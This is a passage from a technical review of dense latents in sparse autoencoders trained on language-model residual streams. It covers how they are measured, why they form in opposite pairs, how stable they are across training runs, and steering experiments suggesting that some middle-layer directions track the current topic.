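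High variance is also a poor guide to what a direction carries. When Delisle and Tan used the first component alone to predict several quantities, with all tokens included, it accounted for at most 1.4% of the variance in token frequency in eight models. The other directions together accounted for over 91%. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports that the main axes of variance are nearly perpendicular to the direction of the model's prediction, with the angle narrowing to between 73° and 82° at the last layer. Random directions in such a large space are also nearly perpendicular, so this is weak evidence that models actively separate the two. But it does mean that searching by variance can miss directions that affect the output.

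### Density and contribution to the norm

Sun and colleagues studied the density of latents in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google released for the layers of Gemma 2. They used the version with about 16,000 latents per layer, in which each latent outputs zero below its own learned threshold. Sun and colleagues took the densities from Neuronpedia, a public website with statistics on SAE latents. For SAEs they trained themselves, they counted activations over 100 million tokens of web text.

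Density does not measure how a latent's active tokens are arranged. *ADAPT* (2026), which is about generating text that activates a chosen latent, treats the two separately. It sorts Gemma Scope latents by density, by how narrow a range of tokens each is active on, and by how varied its most activating tokens are, then samples 486 latents from the combinations across six layers.

Multiplying the length of a latent's decoder column by its activation can overstate how much the latent adds to the residual vector, because contributions from different latents can cancel. Suppose two latents have decoder columns $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, and both have an activation of 10. They contribute $(6, 8)$ and $(6, -8)$, which add up to $(12, 0)$. Each latent writes mostly along the second axis, but the residual vector has no component there. Removing either latent leaves a component of 8 or −8 along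 that axis, which the original vector didn't have.

Something like this seems to happen in real SAEs. In each of four models, Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage and removed only the part of each latent's contribution outside the first principal component. This reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent. It is therefore safer to measure magnitude by projecting the residual vector onto the direction, as in the definition of $M_j(t)$, and to treat a large SAE contribution with a small projection as a warning sign.

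### How long active runs last

A run is an unbroken stretch of tokens on which a latent is active. Dense latents have longer runs than sparse ones by chance alone, so Sun and colleagues divide the mean run length by the length expected if activity at each token were independent of the others. At density $D$, each active token is followed by another with probability $D$, so the expected run is

$$1 + D + D^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-D}.$$

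The normalised run length is the observed mean run, $L$ tokens, divided by the expected run at density $D$, which is $1/(1-D)$ tokens. This gives $L(1-D)$. At a density of 0.3, the expected run is 1.43 tokens, so a mean run of 10 tokens gives a normalised run length of 7. The same mean run gives 9.9 at a density of 0.01 and 2 at a density of 0.8.

This measure depends only on pairs of neighbouring tokens. If the normalised run length is $N$, the correlation between a latent's activity at one token and at the next is $1 - 1/N$ (ignoring the ends of texts), or 0.86 when $N$ is 7. A single interruption can therefore change the result a lot. For example, a latent that is on for 21 tokens except the eleventh, where it falls just below its threshold, has two runs of 10. The persistence measure of Luo and colleagues is less sensitive to such interruptions because it follows the projection whether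 or not the latent fires.

Long runs don't imply a topic, either. A latent that turns on for the last 400 tokens of every 1,024-token text has a density of 0.39 and a normalised run length of 244, but it carries only the position in the text. Sun and colleagues left such latents out of their plot of run lengths because the values were so extreme. They noticed that some of the other dense latents, particularly in the middle layers, stay active over long stretches that position can't explain.

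To test whether a long-lasting signal depends on the document, Luo and colleagues built control texts by joining sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but removes the shared subject. In both models they studied, the projections fell back to their average faster in the control texts. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) similarly measures a feature's "persistence lift", which is the probability that the feature fires in two adjacent chunks of one document minus the probability that it fires in two chunks of matching length from different documents.

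A feature that fires in a random 90% of chunks has a lift of 0, while one that fires in every chunk of 10% of documents, and nowhere else, has a lift of $0.1 - 0.1^2 = 0.09$. Subtracting the second probability removes the advantage of frequent firing, but lifts still aren't comparable between features of different densities. The highest possible lift for a feature active in a share $p$ of chunks is $p - p^2$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and less than 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01. A feature for a rare topic therefore gets a low score even if it stays active for as long as the topic lasts. Dividing the lift by $p - p^2$ would correct for this.

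### The classes of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues used automatic tests to sort the dense latents of every layer into classes. The table shows four of these. Two others are context-binding latents, which they identified by steering the model, and latents aligned with directions that have little direct effect on the next token.

| Class | Measurement | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation between the projection and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Above 0.4, in either direction |
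| Meaningful word | AUC for predicting activity from the type of word | Above 0.75 |
| First principal component | Cosine similarity between the latent and the component | Above 0.75 |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted, or 100 most suppressed, tokens with the same first character | At least 90% |

The rank correlation compares the order of two sets of numbers rather than their values. Sun and colleagues computed it over 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. The correlation can only detect a steady rise or fall, so a latent that was high at both ends of a sentence and low in the middle could score zero. A correlation of 0.4 is modest, accounting for 16% of the variance in the ranks.

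The test uses full stops and line breaks as imperfect stand-ins for sentence and paragraph boundaries. One paragraph latent in layer 5 did not respond to line breaks that Sun and colleagues inserted purely as formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks better than the test does. Paragraphs usually end with a full stop, so the test also does not separate sentence latents from paragraph latents well.

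For the meaningful-word test, Sun and colleagues used 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English in which every word has a part-of-speech label. They counted nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as meaningful words. They settled on this broad category after narrower ones, such as verbs alone, predicted latent activity less well. Because the predictor is yes-or-no, the AUC is the average of the share of active tokens that are meaningful words and the share of inactive tokens that aren't. Many dense latents in the early layers reach an AUC of about 0.8.

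The AUC test is too lenient for latents that fire on only some of the meaningful words. Suppose half of all tokens are meaningful words, and a latent fires on 20% of tokens, all of them nouns related to the current topic. Every active token is then a meaningful word, and 50 of every 80 inactive tokens aren't, so the AUC is $(1 + 0.625)/2 = 0.81$. The latent would pass as a meaningful-word latent even though it tracked topics. If half of all tokens are meaningful words, any latent that fires only on meaningful words scores above 0.75. This may partly explain why Sun and colleagues found that latents from several other classes often passed this test too. They resolved these overlaps with a fixed priority order, with meaningful words second to last, so the counts for each class depend partly on that order.

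The principal component test shows which way a direction points but not what it does. Typically, two opposite latents reconstruct most of the first component, and they are hard to interpret from the text they fire on. Even the top five components contain little of the other dense latents. A latent with a cosine of 0.75 to the component can pass the test even though 44% of its squared length lies outside the component, so it can also carry other information. The component also depends on which tokens are analyzed, as the drop from 76.5% to 14.9% in Gemma-2-2B shows. The test also misses the many weakly aligned latents that Delisle and Tan found together reconstruct the first component.

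For the alphabet test, Sun and colleagues multiplied each decoder column by the matrix that turns the final residual vector into scores for the vocabulary. This shows which tokens the latent directly makes more or less likely. In layer 25, the last layer, 114 latents passed. Of these, 21 were dense, which is 20% of the layer's dense latents. One of these has a density of 0.15, and 97 of its top 100 tokens begin with M. These latents concern the first letter of the next token rather than the current one. The test can't detect effects that pass through later layers, so it is much less informative for a latent in the middle of the model. It also ignores the size of the effect, since even a latent with almost no effect on the output has a top 100.

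### Why over half remain unexplained

Sun and colleagues suggest a few reasons why so many dense latents fit no class. Some may be noisy sums of many sparse features, with no meaning of their own. Others may be mixtures of real dense features. If two features are active on nearly every token, an SAE gains little sparsity by giving each its own latent, and latents for their sum and difference can reconstruct the same vectors.

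Latents that mix features would fail the tests even if the underlying features were simple. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the distance from the last full stop, and the SAE mixes it equally with an unrelated feature of the same variance. Each of the two latents would have a correlation of about $0.5/\sqrt{2} = 0.35$, below the cutoff, so the tests would miss a position feature that they would have found in an unmixed latent. The unexplained majority therefore shouldn't count as evidence for or against hidden topic directions. The cutoffs are also rough, and Sun and colleagues chose them for illustration, with one SAE per layer of a single model.

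### Changes with depth

The explained dense latents change in type from layer to layer. Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are common before layer 10, and the meaningful-word latents also appear mainly in early layers. Latents for position in the whole text occur throughout. The share of latents above each density threshold from 0.05 to 0.3 is nearly constant between layers 5 and 23, then rises in the last two layers, where output signals such as the alphabet latents appear.

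To check whether the directions themselves stay the same, Sun and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by latents with a density above 0.2. A subspace contains every vector that can be made by combining a group of directions. Principal angles measure how much two subspaces overlap. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other, and each later one is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from their own subspaces. The floor and a wall of a room meet along a line, so their first principal angle is 0° and their second is 90°.

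Sun and colleagues took the median angle for every pair of layers. Layers 0 to 4 share one subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ from both. Lowering the density threshold to 0.1 gives the same pattern with less overlap. As a control, they chose 100 random non-dense latents at each layer and found angles close to 90° between all layers. This control is weak because two random samples from about 16,000 latents would contain mostly different features even if every feature stayed in place. It shows that the overlap among dense latents isn't due to chance, but not that dense latents are more stable than sparse ones.

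A stable subspace also doesn't show that each direction in it keeps the same role across layers. The model could rotate its signals within the subspace, so that a direction carrying the topic at layer 12 carried something else at layer 20. Some stability is likely anyway, because the residual stream is a running sum.

### A single autoencoder for every layer

When each layer has its own SAE, it is hard to follow one latent through the model, because latent 500 in layer 12 has no fixed connection to latent 500 in layer 13. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the vectors from all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but for a single token a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer could differ between tokens. They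 had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on afterwards.

One study measured how widely a latent's activation spreads across layers in models ranging from Pythia-70m to Llama 3.2 3B. It used the variance of the latent's layer position, which is zero for a given token if the latent is active at only one layer. The variance for a single token was only about 1–10% of the variance for the same latent over all tokens, which was in turn 54–88% of the variance over all latents together.

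One possible explanation is that layers use different coordinates for the same information. To allow for this, Lawson and colleagues applied the tuned lens, a learned linear map that translates each layer's vector into the form used by the last layer. Latents then spread over somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

This seems to conflict with the stable dense subspace in layers 10 to 22 because the two studies measured different things. Lawson and colleagues gave every latent equal weight, and nearly all latents are sparse, so the dense ones barely affect their averages. Sun and colleagues compared the directions available at each layer without checking whether any stayed active for a particular token.

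The multi-layer SAE standardises each vector and keeps only the 32 strongest latents. A signal with a constant projection can therefore drop out of the top 32 as later layers add larger signals, even though it is still in the residual stream. Projecting the layer-20 vector onto the original direction is a better test of whether a topic signal from layer 12 is still there than checking whether the same latent is active.

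## Are dense directions in the model, or made by the autoencoder?

The subspace that dense latents cover is probably a real part of the model's residual stream, because few dense latents form when researchers remove it before training an SAE. The individual latents are partly a product of the SAE, because another training run can divide the same subspace differently, and a change to the training penalty can eliminate dense latents with little downside. It is also unclear whether the subspace contains features that are themselves dense, since many overlapping sparse features could have the same effect.

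### Why training for sparsity allows dense latents

An SAE is meant to describe each token with a few specific latents, so a latent that is active on a third of all tokens looks like a training fault. Researchers at Anthropic often assumed that such latents were noise.

However, the usual sparsity penalty doesn't discourage density in any particular latent. The Gemma Scope SAEs use an L0 penalty, which charges a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each active latent. As Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025) of Google DeepMind point out in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the average penalty depends only on the sum of the densities:

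$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f(x)\rVert_0\right] = \lambda \sum_j D_j.$$

One latent with a density of 0.3 adds as much to the sparsity penalty as 300 latents with a density of 0.001. A similar argument applies to TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents.

A dense latent therefore has to reduce the reconstruction error by at least as much as it increases the penalty. Suppose that a latent's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and that a vector has a positive projection $p$ on it after we subtract the SAE's bias. Activating the latent reduces the squared error by up to $p^2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so it lowers the loss if $p^2 > \lambda$. The latent will be dense if the projection exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$ on many tokens. Density then depends on both the model, which determines the projections, and the SAE's penalty. Training can also settle on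 a poor solution, in which case a latent could be dense without lowering the loss.

### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether SAE training produces dense latents regardless of what is in the residual stream. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, with a billion tokens of web text. They then removed the subspace of its dense latents from every residual vector and trained a new SAE on the remainder. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the dense subspace, removing it replaces $x$ with

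$$x' = x - UU^{\top}x.$$

As a control, they trained a third SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the comparison for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control, and Sun and colleagues describe the number as virtually none. This is good evidence that the training method doesn't produce a set number of dense latents whatever the data. A TopK SAE must use the same number of latents on each token before and after the removal, so if that requirement alone made latents dense, new ones should have replaced the old.

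The control is flawed because it matches the number of latents but not the amount of variance. A latent that is active on 30% of tokens usually accounts for much more variance than one active on 0.1%, so removing any subspace with that much variance might have reduced the number of dense latents. But the control probably removed more dimensions than the main experiment did, because most dense latents come in opposite pairs and each pair spans only one dimension. The result therefore isn't due to removing more dimensions.

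Sun and colleagues ran the experiment only on the last layer, which is a larger limitation for the question of topics. In the Gemma Scope SAE for that layer, about 40% of the dense latents align with directions that have little direct effect on the next token, and some of the others are alphabet latents. The candidates for topic signals are in the middle layers. They may well behave the same way, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

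Sun and colleagues also counted dense latents during training. The number levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so longer training probably wouldn't remove them. The researchers take this as further evidence that dense latents reflect the residual stream. This evidence seems weak, because a flaw in the training objective would also produce a stable number.

### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

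To find antipodal pairs, Sun and colleagues compare each latent's encoder and decoder vectors with those of every other latent. The antipodality score of latent $i$ is

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\left[\cos\left(e_i, e_j\right)\cdot\cos\left(d_i, d_j\right)\right],$$

where $e_i$ is the latent's encoder row and $d_i$ its decoder column. For example, if two latents have an encoder cosine of −0.95 and a decoder cosine of −0.97, their product is 0.92. Two unrelated latents score close to 0. Near-duplicates would also score high, since the product of two positive cosines is positive, but Sun and colleagues checked that scores close to 1 occur only when both cosines are close to −1.

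Most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those with density over 0.3. The pattern also holds in an SAE for GPT-2, and in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, the latter being the type used in Gemma Scope. A workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (2025), also reports nearly antipodal pairs that together reconstruct particular directions.

Suppose the projection on a direction $u$ ranges from −3 to 3. Since latents can't be negative, one with decoder column $u$ can reconstruct only the positive values, and a second with column $-u$ has to supply the negative ones:

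$$p\,u = \max(0, p)\,u + \max(0, -p)\,(-u).$$

A single latent could cover the whole range if the SAE's bias contained $-3u$, since the latent could then take the value $p + 3$, which is never negative. But it would be active on almost every token. With a pair, both latents can be inactive when the projection is small, which lowers the L0 penalty. This is probably why pairs are so common.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) had earlier suggested that some dense latents result from a failure in optimisation. In several SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they often found opposite pairs among the ten densest latents. The less dense latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable, and they conjectured that one latent was cancelling spurious activations of the other.

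Two latents can cancel only when both are active on the same token, but a pair that covers a signed line should never be active together. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun et al., 2025), an earlier workshop paper, reports that paired latents never occur together. This supports the signed-line explanation, at least for the SAEs studied in that paper. The SAEs for GPT-2 small may still have had some cancelling pairs.

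However, a line doesn't necessarily represent a single variable. A model could place two unrelated features in opposite directions along one line if they rarely occur together, and the SAE would learn the same pair of latents.

### A stable subspace with unstable latents

Each SAE starts from random weights, so researchers can retrain it with a different seed and check whether the same latents appear. Sun and colleagues found in a workshop paper that the individual dense latents change with the seed, but the subspace they span stays largely the same.

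One likely reason is that an SAE gains little sparsity by separating dense features. To see how little, suppose two independent features lie along perpendicular lines, and each is present on a share $q$ of tokens. If the SAE's latents follow those two lines, it needs $2q$ active latents per token on average. If its latents follow lines rotated by 45° instead, both lines are in use whenever either feature is present, so it needs

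$$2\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) = 2q(2-q).$$

For features present on a fraction $q$ of tokens, the rotated version needs $2-q$ times as many active latents. That is nearly twice as many when $q$ is 1%, so training strongly favors the right lines, but only 10% more when $q$ is 90%.

Seed dependence isn't limited to dense latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs.

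In that study, the unstable latents were mostly rare. Latents that reappeared in at most 5% of the SAEs were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that reappeared in at least 95%. Dense latents are a tiny minority, so we can infer little about them from these averages. The result on synthetic data is more relevant. When the known features lay in a low-dimensional subspace, the SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features, as in the workshop result for dense latents.

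Gerasimov and colleagues also report that the unstable latents of GPT-2 span similar subspaces in different runs. But these subspaces have an effective dimension around 60% of the full space's, and even two random subspaces of that size would overlap a lot. A close match between seeds would be more informative for dense latents, which probably span a much smaller subspace. The workshop paper's abstract gives no figures for how close that match is.

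Labeling a single dense latent is therefore risky. A researcher might find that latent 500 tracks the distance from the last paragraph break, while an SAE trained with another seed has two latents that each track a mixture of that distance and something else. Intervening on a single latent is risky too, because if a feature lies midway between two perpendicular latents, removing one latent's direction leaves half of the feature's squared length. It is better to search the whole dense subspace for the direction that best predicts a property, then check that this direction also lies in the dense subspace from another seed.

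Stability across seeds doesn't prove that a subspace consists of features, either. Principal component analysis returns the same high-variance subspace every time, whether or not the model uses it as a unit. And if the training objective distorts the latents, it may distort them in every run.

### Dense features in a transcoder

Chen and Batson (2025), in Anthropic's *Interpretable dense features*, studied a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs a vector from itself, a transcoder predicts the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks from their inputs. They inspected the ten densest of their transcoder's 30 million features and proposed plausible interpretations for six.

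Many of the ten concern tokenization or grammar rather than topics or entities. One is active on content words, another on line breaks, and another on commas. One marks tokens that are unlikely to end a sentence, and another marks tokens that might end a sentence or clause.

Chen and Batson were surprised to find interpretable dense features in a dictionary of 30 million, because they expected training to split broad features into many narrower ones. Since these features stayed dense, they suspect that all ten have some interpretable role. This is a guess for the four they couldn't interpret, and they describe their interpretations of the other six as best attempts. Still, the result makes it less likely that dense features exist only because an SAE has too few latents to split them.

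The transcoder's dense features don't form antipodal pairs. The features for content words, line breaks and commas have pairwise cosines of about 0.5. The features for unlikely and possible sentence endings have nearly complementary meanings, but their cosine is only −0.14. Chen and Batson explain that SAE latents represent positions along a line, while transcoder features represent transformations, so there is no reason for a transcoder feature to have a counterpart with the opposite effect. The SAE's antipodal pairs seem to result from how it represents positions along a line, even if the line itself is in the model.

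### Penalties that remove dense latents

If researchers can train a good SAE without dense latents, perhaps the dense latents weren't needed. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried this by adding a term that grows with the square of each latent's density. Up to constant factors, the penalty has the form

$$\lambda \sum_j D_j\left(1 + \frac{D_j}{D_0}\right),$$

where $D_0$ sets the density at which the added term becomes as large as the original one. With $D_0 = 0.1$, a latent with a density of 0.4 costs $0.4 \times 5 = 2$, in units of $\lambda$. Ten latents with a density of 0.04 cost 0.56 altogether, although under the ordinary L0 penalty they would cost the same as the single dense latent.

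They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated the dense latents and barely changed the rest of the density distribution. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty at the same number of active latents, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

They also had a language model explain each latent and predict its activations from the explanation, then scored the predictions. When they weighted the scores by density, so that latents active on more tokens counted for more, the new SAEs tended to do better than the standard ones. Scores tended to fall as density rose in both kinds of SAE, although some frequently active latents in the new SAEs were still interpretable.

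The dense signals may still be important, even though the penalty makes reconstruction only slightly worse. The residual vectors haven't changed, so for the SAE to reconstruct them nearly as well, other latents must take over most of what the dense ones contributed. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that the penalty may divide a dense latent into several sparser ones that are just as hard to interpret, and they aren't sure that removing dense latents is the right goal. A commenter on their post raises a stronger objection, that dense latents might be basis directions for a dense subspace, in which case splitting them would take the SAE further from the model's own features.

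The penalty experiment and the retraining experiment are therefore compatible. Sun and colleagues retrained the SAE on changed vectors with the same objective, and most dense latents disappeared because there was less for them to reconstruct. Rajamanoharan and colleagues changed only the objective, and the SAE reconstructed nearly the same content with sparser latents.

Other changes to the objective can also have large effects. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an SAE trained only on reconstruction that had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction, while an SAE whose training also took account of the model's downstream activations had two. The number of latents near a direction is therefore a poor measure of its importance to the model.

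Google has since used a frequency penalty for a whole release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which contains SAEs for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. One penalty holds the number of active latents near a target, and another suppresses high-frequency latents. The release includes SAEs trained with different random seeds, which should help research on stability. But it is a poor place to look for dense latents because the training suppresses them, and finding few there would be weak evidence about Gemma 3 itself.

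### Interpretability scores on random transformers

Part of the case for dense latents is that people can interpret them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show why this isn't enough in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in new text activated that latent.

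Trained and random transformers had similar scores in many settings, particularly in the larger models, and reconstruction quality was often similar too. Scores were near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding. A random network still passes on information about its input, so an SAE can learn latents for particular tokens, and these latents are easy to explain.

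In the trained models, latents in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they stayed specific to one or a few. A good explanation of a latent is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to compute something, especially if the latent follows individual tokens, as a latent for commas does. The paragraph latent that ignored formatting line breaks is more convincing, because no single token determines when it is active.

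Heap and colleagues compared scores but did not compare densities. A more direct test would be to count the dense latents in SAEs for random transformers. If there were as many as in trained models, dense directions would probably come from the text and the architecture rather than from what the model had learned.

### Sums of sparse features

The noisy sums that Sun and colleagues suspect behind some dense latents can arise easily. Suppose 300 independent features are each present on 0.1% of tokens, and all of them overlap with one direction. At least one is present on

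$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 26\%$$

of tokens. A latent along the shared direction could then have a density of 0.26 even though none of the features is dense.

Most of the evidence above can't rule this out. Removing the shared direction would prevent the dense latent from forming again, as in the retraining experiment. The direction would also be stable across seeds, and it could have an opposite latent if other sparse features overlapped with it negatively.

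The densest latents in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small give some support to both possibilities. Gao and colleagues found the same two densest latents in every SAE they examined, whatever its size. One is active on about 40% of tokens and activates more later in the text, while the other is active on about 35% and activates more earlier in the text. These two look like real dense features. A third latent, active on about 30% of tokens, seems to represent the first position, and a fourth, active on about 20%, seems to represent repetition. But randomly chosen activations of the third and fourth latents mostly appear unrelated to these meanings. Such a latent could combine one clear feature with weak overlaps from many others.

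Researchers could distinguish a dense feature from a sum of sparse features by testing whether the sparse features' activity predicts when a dense latent fires, and whether anything remains after subtracting their contributions. The distinction matters for latents that seem to follow a text's subject. A sum of sparse topic features could be active on shipping in one text and on football in another, even if the model hasn't assigned the direction to either subject for the length of that text. But if the latent reflects a sum, shipping should activate the same latent in every text. If the model assigns the direction anew in each text, shipping could activate one latent of an antipodal pair in one text and the opposite latent in another.

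## Do dense middle-layer directions track the current topic or entity?

Some dense directions in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B seem to follow the current topic within a text, and steering the model along them can change what it writes about next. It is unclear whether the model reassigns these directions to new topics in each text, or whether each direction has one fixed meaning that is hard to recognise. The evidence is stronger for topics than for entities, and nearly all of it comes from one paper on one model.

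### One pair of latents in two texts

An SAE latent with a clear meaning usually has the same meaning in every text. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, represents the bridge in any text. Sun and colleagues noticed that some dense latents in the middle layers, which they call context-binding latents, behave differently. Within one text, such a latent is active on long stretches that all seem to be about the same thing, but that thing changes from text to text.

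The main example is an antipodal pair of latents in layer 12, 7541 and 2009, which point in opposite directions along the same line. In one text, 7541 is active on facts about a casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 is active on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. The table shows this pair and two others, with two texts for each.

| Layer | Pair | Text | First latent active on | Second latent active on |
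|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7541, 2009 | 1 | Casino facts | Looking for a buyer |
| | | 2 | Healthcare | A press conference |
| 13 | 15275, 11449 | 1 | Children's mental health | Mentions of the podcast |
| | | 2 | Promotions at the restaurant chain Dave & Buster's | Financial measures |
| 12 | 14906, 14599 | 1 | Descriptions of a game | The teams, and winning or losing |
| | | 2 | Text or numbers related to sunrise | Years or locations |

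Sun and colleagues also observed that the active latent in a pair often switches when the main topic or entity changes. They therefore suggest that the direction acts as a register in the residual stream that tracks the currently active concept. They give examples of this but do not count how often the switches coincide with a change of topic.

Most of the examples concern topics, or aspects of a story, rather than entities. The first text is presumably about the same casino throughout, yet the active latent changes when the text moves from describing the casino to selling it. A direction that tracked the entity should have kept the same activation. A better test for entities would use texts that alternate between two people who do similar things, so that only the person changes.

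The SAE also partly creates the contrast between the two concepts in a text. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) worked out the best SAE for data on a single line, with a penalty on the total size of the activations. If more than half the data points share the lowest value, one latent is enough. Otherwise the best solution has exactly two, pointing in opposite directions, even if some of the data form a separate cluster far out along the line. When the penalty is small, the SAE's bias sits at the median of the data and each latent covers one side of it. The Gemma Scope SAEs use a different penalty, so the theory applies only roughly, but Dorrell notes that the pairs disappear in SAEs whose latents can be negative.

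Latents 7541 and 2009 are therefore probably two halves of a single variable, split near its typical value. When latent 2009 is active, the variable is lower than usual. This doesn't mean the model represents the search for a buyer as the opposite of facts about a casino.

Examples like these are weak evidence by themselves. Two passages on different subjects have different average residual vectors, so their average projections differ at least slightly along nearly every direction. With enough dense pairs to choose from, some will separate any two passages in a text.

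### The steering test

To find out whether these directions affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues ran the following test on each antipodal pair:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens from RedPajama, a public collection of training data. The text ended just after a line break, where the model could plausibly continue in several ways.
2. For each latent in the pair, they collected the phrases in that text on which it was active for at least five tokens in a row.
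3. They let the model write a completion without steering. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, judged whether the completion was more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
4. They had the model write two more completions, one steered towards each latent, and put the same question to the judge.

To steer towards the first latent, they replaced the residual vector $x$ of the last token with

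$$x' = x - Px + 2a_1 d_1$$

at each step of the generation. Here $P$ projects onto the subspace that the two decoder columns span, $d_1$ is the first latent's decoder column, and $a_1$ is that latent's earlier activation in the same text. Subtracting $Px$ first means that the component along the pair's line ends up at the same value whatever it was before. The two columns aren't exactly opposite, so they span a plane rather than a line, and the subtraction also removes a second direction that may have nothing to do with the pair's function. But it does so equally in both steered runs.

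A flip is a steered completion that the judge assigns differently from the unsteered one. A flip is correct if the new assignment matches the direction of steering. Suppose the unsteered completion of the casino text continues with the search for a buyer. If steering towards 7541 produces a completion about the casino's facilities, that is a correct flip. If steering towards 2009 produces more about the buyer, there is no flip, so the run doesn't count towards the score. The score for a pair is the fraction of flips that are correct.

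The layer 13 pair in the table above, 15275 and 11449, scored 81.5%. The layer 12 pair 14906 and 14599 scored 76.5%.

Steering that merely disrupted the model would score about 50%. If a push has the same effect in either direction, both steered runs contain equally many changes from the second latent's concept to the first's. These changes count as correct in the run steered towards the first latent and as incorrect in the other run. The same holds for changes the opposite way, so the correct and incorrect flips balance, even if the text strongly favours one of the concepts. (This leaves out unclear judgements, which are rare when the examples come from the same text.)

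The high scores are unlikely to be due to luck. Sun and colleagues plotted only pairs with at least 40 flips in which at least one latent has a density above 0.2. A pair with no directed effect and 40 independent flips would score above 75% about once in 3,000 tries, so even the best of a few hundred such pairs would seldom score that high. Selecting the top pairs still probably inflates their scores somewhat.

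The score also excludes runs in which steering changed nothing. A pair with 50 flips, 40 of them correct, scores 80% whether those flips came from 100 runs or 1,000, although the direction has far more influence in the first case. The context-binding class required a score above 75%, so membership depends on how well flips match the steering, regardless of how often steering causes a flip.

### The missing random-direction control

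Sun and colleagues don't report steering along random directions. Steering both ways, as they did, accounts for general disruption, but it can't show that the effect is specific to dense pairs. Perhaps pushing the residual vector towards almost any earlier passage makes the model return to that passage's topic.

A suitable control would treat a random direction as if it were a pair. The experimenter would mark the stretches of text with the highest and lowest projections on that direction, collect phrases of at least five tokens from each, steer both ways along the direction, and score the results with the same judge. If random directions also scored around 75%, the steering result would reflect a general property of residual vectors, whereas a score around 50% would make the case for dense pairs much stronger.

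The dense pairs with lower scores are a partial control, since they show that not every dense direction has this effect. But the size of the push depends on each latent's activation, so some of these pairs may have scored lower only because their pushes were weaker.

In an experiment from *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), the eight directions with the most variance moved a model's output a fifth as much as random directions did, so we can't assume that random directions would do worse.

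Sun and colleagues selected latents by density and by how long they stay active, but did not measure their magnitude. The context-binding pairs could make up a large part of the residual vector or a very small one, so the results don't show whether large directions carry topics.

### Comparing completions with other texts

If 7541 had an obvious meaning that held in every text, a judge should recognise it from examples in any text. So Sun and colleagues also had the judge compare the completions with active phrases from other texts. The table gives the share of judgements that were unclear for the pairs with the highest flip scores, which are the best cases rather than typical ones.

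| Pair | Layer | Unclear, examples from other texts | Unclear, examples from the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11575, 2411 | 14 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| 2291, 13295 | 12 | 76.0% | 2.8% |
| 3517, 46 | 13 | 74.2% | 3.6% |
| 14906, 14599 | 12 | 71.7% | 5.1% |
| 7541, 2009 | 12 | 71.1% | 4.3% |
| 15275, 11449 | 13 | 70.4% | 2.9% |
| 6699, 1802 | 14 | 67.8% | 3.7% |
| 10495, 491 | 17 | 66.9% | 5.1% |
| 2889, 8811 | 16 | 66.5% | 2.4% |
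| 8515, 15297 | 14 | 60.3% | 4.1% |
| 12613, 7655 | 13 | 53.1% | 2.8% |

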